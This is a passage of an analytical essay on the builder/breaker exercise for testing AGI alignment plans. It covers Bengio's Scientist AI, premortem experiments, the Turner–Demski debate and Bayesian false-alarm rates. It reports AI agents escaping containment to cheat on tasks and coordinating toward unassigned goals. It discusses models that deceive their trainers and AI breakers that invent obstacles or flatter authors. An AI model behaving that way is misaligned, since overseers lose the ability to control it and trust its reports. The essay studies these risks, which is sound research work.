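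Critics doubt both the safety and the strategy. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that Bengio's method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. In an online discussion of the interview, one commenter expected an army whose AI does the shooting to beat an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim.

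Another commenter imagined that a Scientist AI gives some strategy for building superintelligence an 88.5% chance of ending in doom. A few sensible people would drop the strategy, but many others would never ask the AI, and some would go ahead anyway to finish before the reckless ones. This is a much better counterexample to Langosco's second version than a rival who disbelieves the oracle, because the forecast is correct and some people proceed despite believing it.

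#### When the agents are already here

In Langosco's story, the rival arrives six months after the oracle. In 2026, companies already use agents widely, while Scientist AI is still in development. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. These agents are not necessarily the AGI of Langosco's story, but it is already too late for a plan that relies on careful developers finishing a predictor before others deploy agents.

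Persuading companies is harder as a result, because they would have to withdraw products that customers are paying for, but anyone trying to persuade them can now cite real incidents as well as forecasts. Bengio is trying to do so himself, without an oracle. In October 2026, he published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer calling on employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they prioritise safety.

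The guardrail, by contrast, has become more useful because there are now many agents to check. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would supplement its forecast.

But Bengio and his co-authors said in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so LawZero has to keep pace with the companies it hopes to make safer. Wiblin, who conducted the April interview, estimates that a predictor on that scale would cost billions, and says critics fear it will arrive too late to matter. The companies would also have to accept a filter that sometimes stops their agents from working. If Gwern's argument is right, a competitor without such a filter would have the advantage.

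The plan now is to attach honest predictors to existing agents, later replace those agents with ones built from the predictor, and get governments to agree on rules that stop companies from skipping either step. It assumes governments will act while the guardrails can still keep up. The author has changed the AI in every round but still hasn't dealt with the rival, so the next proposal should probably start with the agreement between governments.

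## Does the exercise improve judgement?

Nobody seems to have tested Langosco's exercise. His essay gives no results from the early version he ran as a workshop, and there is no published comparison between people who did the exercise and people who spent the same hours reading. The indirect evidence comes from people who played similar games and from experiments on premortems. Most of it is about whether people found the activity useful or lost confidence in a plan, which is easier to measure than whether they judged the plan correctly.

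### What participants gained

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth calls his 2022 session with about fifteen people "delightfully chaotic" and says many of them complained that the shared document was unmanageable. He thought sticky notes on a wall might work better, and that it might help to have some people only attack. Participants told him they got a lot out of doing each of his workshops once, but he had no idea whether the workshops taught lasting skills.

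Wentworth's other evidence is that Christiano, after years on supposed dead ends, reached ontology identification within months of adopting the method. But those earlier years may explain why he then progressed so quickly. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a decade of progress in his thinking, with one idea leading to the next. Wentworth also says that he and a third researcher, Scott Garrabrant, came to the same sub-problem by very different paths, so the method was apparently not essential. Nobody has counted the researchers who adopted the method and made no progress.

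More people tried the method in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas about the diamond in the vault. According to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".) In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who was on the center's board, had encouraged people to enter, and several entrants described their experience in the comments.

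Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on it, and his proposals would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He didn't think he had made real progress on alignment, but he had achieved his aim of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism took a week off work for it and learned most of what there was to learn in the first three days. The manager's proposal handled the counterexamples in the report but failed on a very similar one. The manager came away more optimistic that humanity could solve alignment, and thought this was partly because they had just been reading some very pessimistic debates.

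A machine learning engineer came up with two strategies in two hours, couldn't break either, and wondered what they had misunderstood. Given Schneier's law, this was sensible. Another entrant later wrote that they got most of the report's value from seeing the builder and breaker at work. They found the worst-case standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk, which is closer to what Langosco asks for. They also conceded that having so many newcomers work on one problem may have reduced independent thinking.

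These people volunteered, and anyone who gave up after an evening had less reason to write about it. They also had expert breakers to answer them, which someone working alone in a blank document does not. The volunteers describe understanding one technical problem better. The manager changed their mind, as Langosco says people should, but nobody can tell whether their new view is more accurate.

### Experiments on premortems

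Langosco likened his exercise to a premortem, which psychologists have tested in experiments, but the best-known figure from that research is misleading. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique in 2007, wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for it by 30%. His source was a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As *The premortem*, an online chapter on the research, points out, they found that people gave about 30% *more* reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. They didn't assess whether the reasons were good, so the figure is nearly useless for judging Langosco's exercise, since he warns breakers against long lists.

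In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu, using one of five methods. Students who imagined that the plan had failed (a "premortem") lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the groups then thought of solutions, the premortem group also regained the most confidence. This procedure looks a lot like a round of breaking and repairing in Langosco's exercise. But the experimenters measured confidence and not accuracy, so the students may have ended up no closer to the truth about the plan.

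In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) got a similar result with 53 students and a more routine plan, in which a university responds to a security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem either alone or in a group, and the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against Langosco's view that discussion matters, because the sample was small and a group could be better at finding flaws without losing more confidence.

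A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which *The premortem* also describes, is much more relevant. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. Expert judges, who didn't know which technique a team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding "black swans", potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

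This experiment finally checked imagined failures against real ones. But every team examined the same plan, which had serious hidden problems, so the experiment doesn't show how many convincing flaws the premortem teams would have found in a plan that worked.

Another experiment tested how well plans worked in the field. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation and took no longer. This result is encouraging, though the cadets could carry out their plans and see what happened.

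Premortems can also have side effects. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, describes three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Someone writing an AGI plan could fall into the same habit by blaming a reckless rival every time. Rivals are a real danger, but a writer who always stops there will never examine the parts of the plan they could have written differently.

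People may also find a flaw and not change the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams with a total of 68 members early in a year-long project. The teams averaged 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Langosco's exercise may do better because it calls for only one or two flaws, and the plan's author must repair the plan or scrap it.

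### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who commented to warn Demski about repeated repairs, thinks the method can make people's judgement worse. In his experience, people hear that an AI might come to care about its own training process and conclude that simple reward training obviously won't work. They may drop the most promising approach because they treat a speculative danger as settled.

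In his example of an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond, Turner conjectured that a network that has so far learned only to predict and imitate data won't contain a detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen whatever concept of a diamond the network already has. Once acting on that concept reliably brings reward, training would put little pressure on the network to develop a rival motive. Turner granted that he might be wrong but thought that experiments on existing networks could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

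In the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski replied that the method allows for both probabilities and experiments. A builder can answer a counterexample by estimating how likely it is. Suppose a plan needs at least one of ten coins to come up heads, and the breaker objects that they could all come up tails. The chance of that is one in 1,024, which may be too high if the failure would be irreversible. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore the objection. If the breaker uncovers an assumption that an experiment could test, the builder can run the experiment next.

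Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the process as he remembered people practising it, and that his point was mostly about the role of experiments. But beginners are likely to practise it that way too. Langosco tells them to look for flaws they believe in, which offers some protection, but he never tells them to stop writing and run an experiment.

Demski and Turner didn't settle the question of the diamond. Demski found Turner's conjecture reasonable for small networks, but argued that a large enough network may already contain, by chance, a part that models the training process as well as a part that represents the intended goal. Training would then have to favour one over the other. Turner expected training to favour the diamond, because simpler concepts are quicker to learn. Demski answered that he would consider the problem of AIs that deceive their trainers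 basically solved if anyone had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process. As far as he knew, people had tried to make that argument and failed.

Turner then said he was making a weaker claim, that the AI may well come to model its training eventually, but by then its earlier motives will be steering what it learns. He also pointed out that Demski's argument would count against any method of scoring an AI in training, even a perfect one, and doubted that Demski believed that. Another reply accepted this conclusion as perhaps the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard. Turner and Demski were both experienced at this kind of argument but couldn't agree on whether the breaker had found a real flaw.

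### What a flaw is worth

Langosco's instructions make false alarms more likely. The breaker phase ends only when confidence in the plan has fallen, so if the plan is sound, the phase can end only if someone wrongly concludes that it is flawed.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano does describe when to move from telling failure stories to testing. If he has a precise algorithm and still can't tell any story about how it fails, the next step is to implement it and see how it works in practice. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, not a proof of safety.

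Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose an author gives a plan a 50% chance of being good, and the breaker finds an apparent flaw in 90% of bad plans. If the breaker also finds one in 10% of good plans, the chance that the plan is good after a find is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

If the breaker finds an apparent flaw in 60% of good plans, the same calculation gives

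(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

| Bad plans with an apparent flaw | Good plans with an apparent flaw | Chance the plan is good after a find | Chance the plan is good if the breaker finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

The last row describes a breaker who keeps searching until they find a flaw. Such a breaker finds one in every plan, so finding one should not by itself change the author's mind. In practice, the time taken to find each flaw is still informative and worth recording, because a flaw that takes ten minutes to find is usually worse news than one that takes a month.

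With the breaker in the second row, finding nothing is more informative than finding something. An empty search raises the author's confidence from 50% to 80%, while a find lowers it only to 40%. For a pessimist who starts at 10%, an empty search raises confidence to about 31% and a find lowers it to about 7%. Yet Langosco treats an empty search as a sign of being stuck.

Langosco's principle about confidence deals only with the 90%, the chance of rejecting a bad plan. Pessimists who try hard to find solutions, as he tells them to, still won't correct their pessimism if their breaker also rejects good solutions. The patterns he hopes people will notice after many rounds are unreliable for the same reason. A breaker who worries about rivals will find rivals in every plan, and may mistake that habit for one of the hard parts of the problem.

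Nobody knows the false alarm rate for AGI plans, but researchers could measure the rate in other fields by extending the torpedo experiment. They could give breakers a mix of old plans that worked and old plans that failed, hide the outcomes, and count the serious flaws the breakers report in each kind.

### Is feedback still missing?

Langosco argued for the exercise in 2023 because researchers had no AGI on which to test their ideas. Even then they had some feedback from weaker systems, including his own coin experiment, and by 2026 they have more. In September, Bengio described incidents in which AI agents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks. A breaker in 2023 would mostly have had to imagine such failures.

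In 2023, a builder might have proposed keeping a powerful AI in a sealed environment. If a breaker objected that the AI could break out, the builder might have called that far-fetched. After the incidents Bengio described, the builder needs a better answer. Breakers can also learn from such incidents. Someone who expected an AI to escape to seize power might have repaired the plan by screening for that ambition, which could easily miss an agent that breaks out only to cheat on a task.

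Demski's side of the argument with Turner suggests some caution. He admitted he was biased against this kind of evidence, because he didn't see how to generalise with high confidence from today's systems to far more capable ones. An agent that breaks out to cheat on a task is a different problem from one that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

This doubt applies more strongly to evidence that a model is safe than to evidence that it is dangerous. Christiano remarked in 2021 that if current models can do a task, future models probably can too. A recorded breakout therefore shows an ability that stronger models are likely to have, even if better training makes them less inclined to use it. A clean record is less informative, since a weak model may behave well only because it lacks the skill to misbehave. Researchers can now look for many flaws by experiment, and Langosco's exercise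 is most useful for the failures that would first appear in systems too powerful to test safely.

### Using an AI as the breaker

People who can't find a good critic can now ask an AI model to attack their plan. The model will readily produce thirty objections, the kind of list Langosco warns against, but the user can ask for only the most important one, with a detailed scenario.

A harder problem is that the model may not be doing its best. Bengio reports that agents cheat on other tasks, so a model could also cheat on this one, for example by making up a convincing obstacle because the author asked for a flaw.

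A breaker will report flaws in good plans if it invents obstacles and miss flaws in bad plans if it gives up early. Suppose a model acting as breaker reports a serious flaw in 60% of bad plans and 40% of good ones. If an author starts out 50% confident that a plan is good, a reported flaw should lower that confidence only to 40%, and a report of no serious flaw should raise it only to 60%.

An author can check for this by giving the model some plans with a planted flaw and some that have already worked in practice. They can also submit the same plan twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's, to see whether the feedback is more favourable when the plan is presented as theirs. They should still decide for themselves whether each flaw is believable, because Langosco designed the exercise to train that judgement. If they rely on the model for this too, they may improve the plan without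 improving their judgement.
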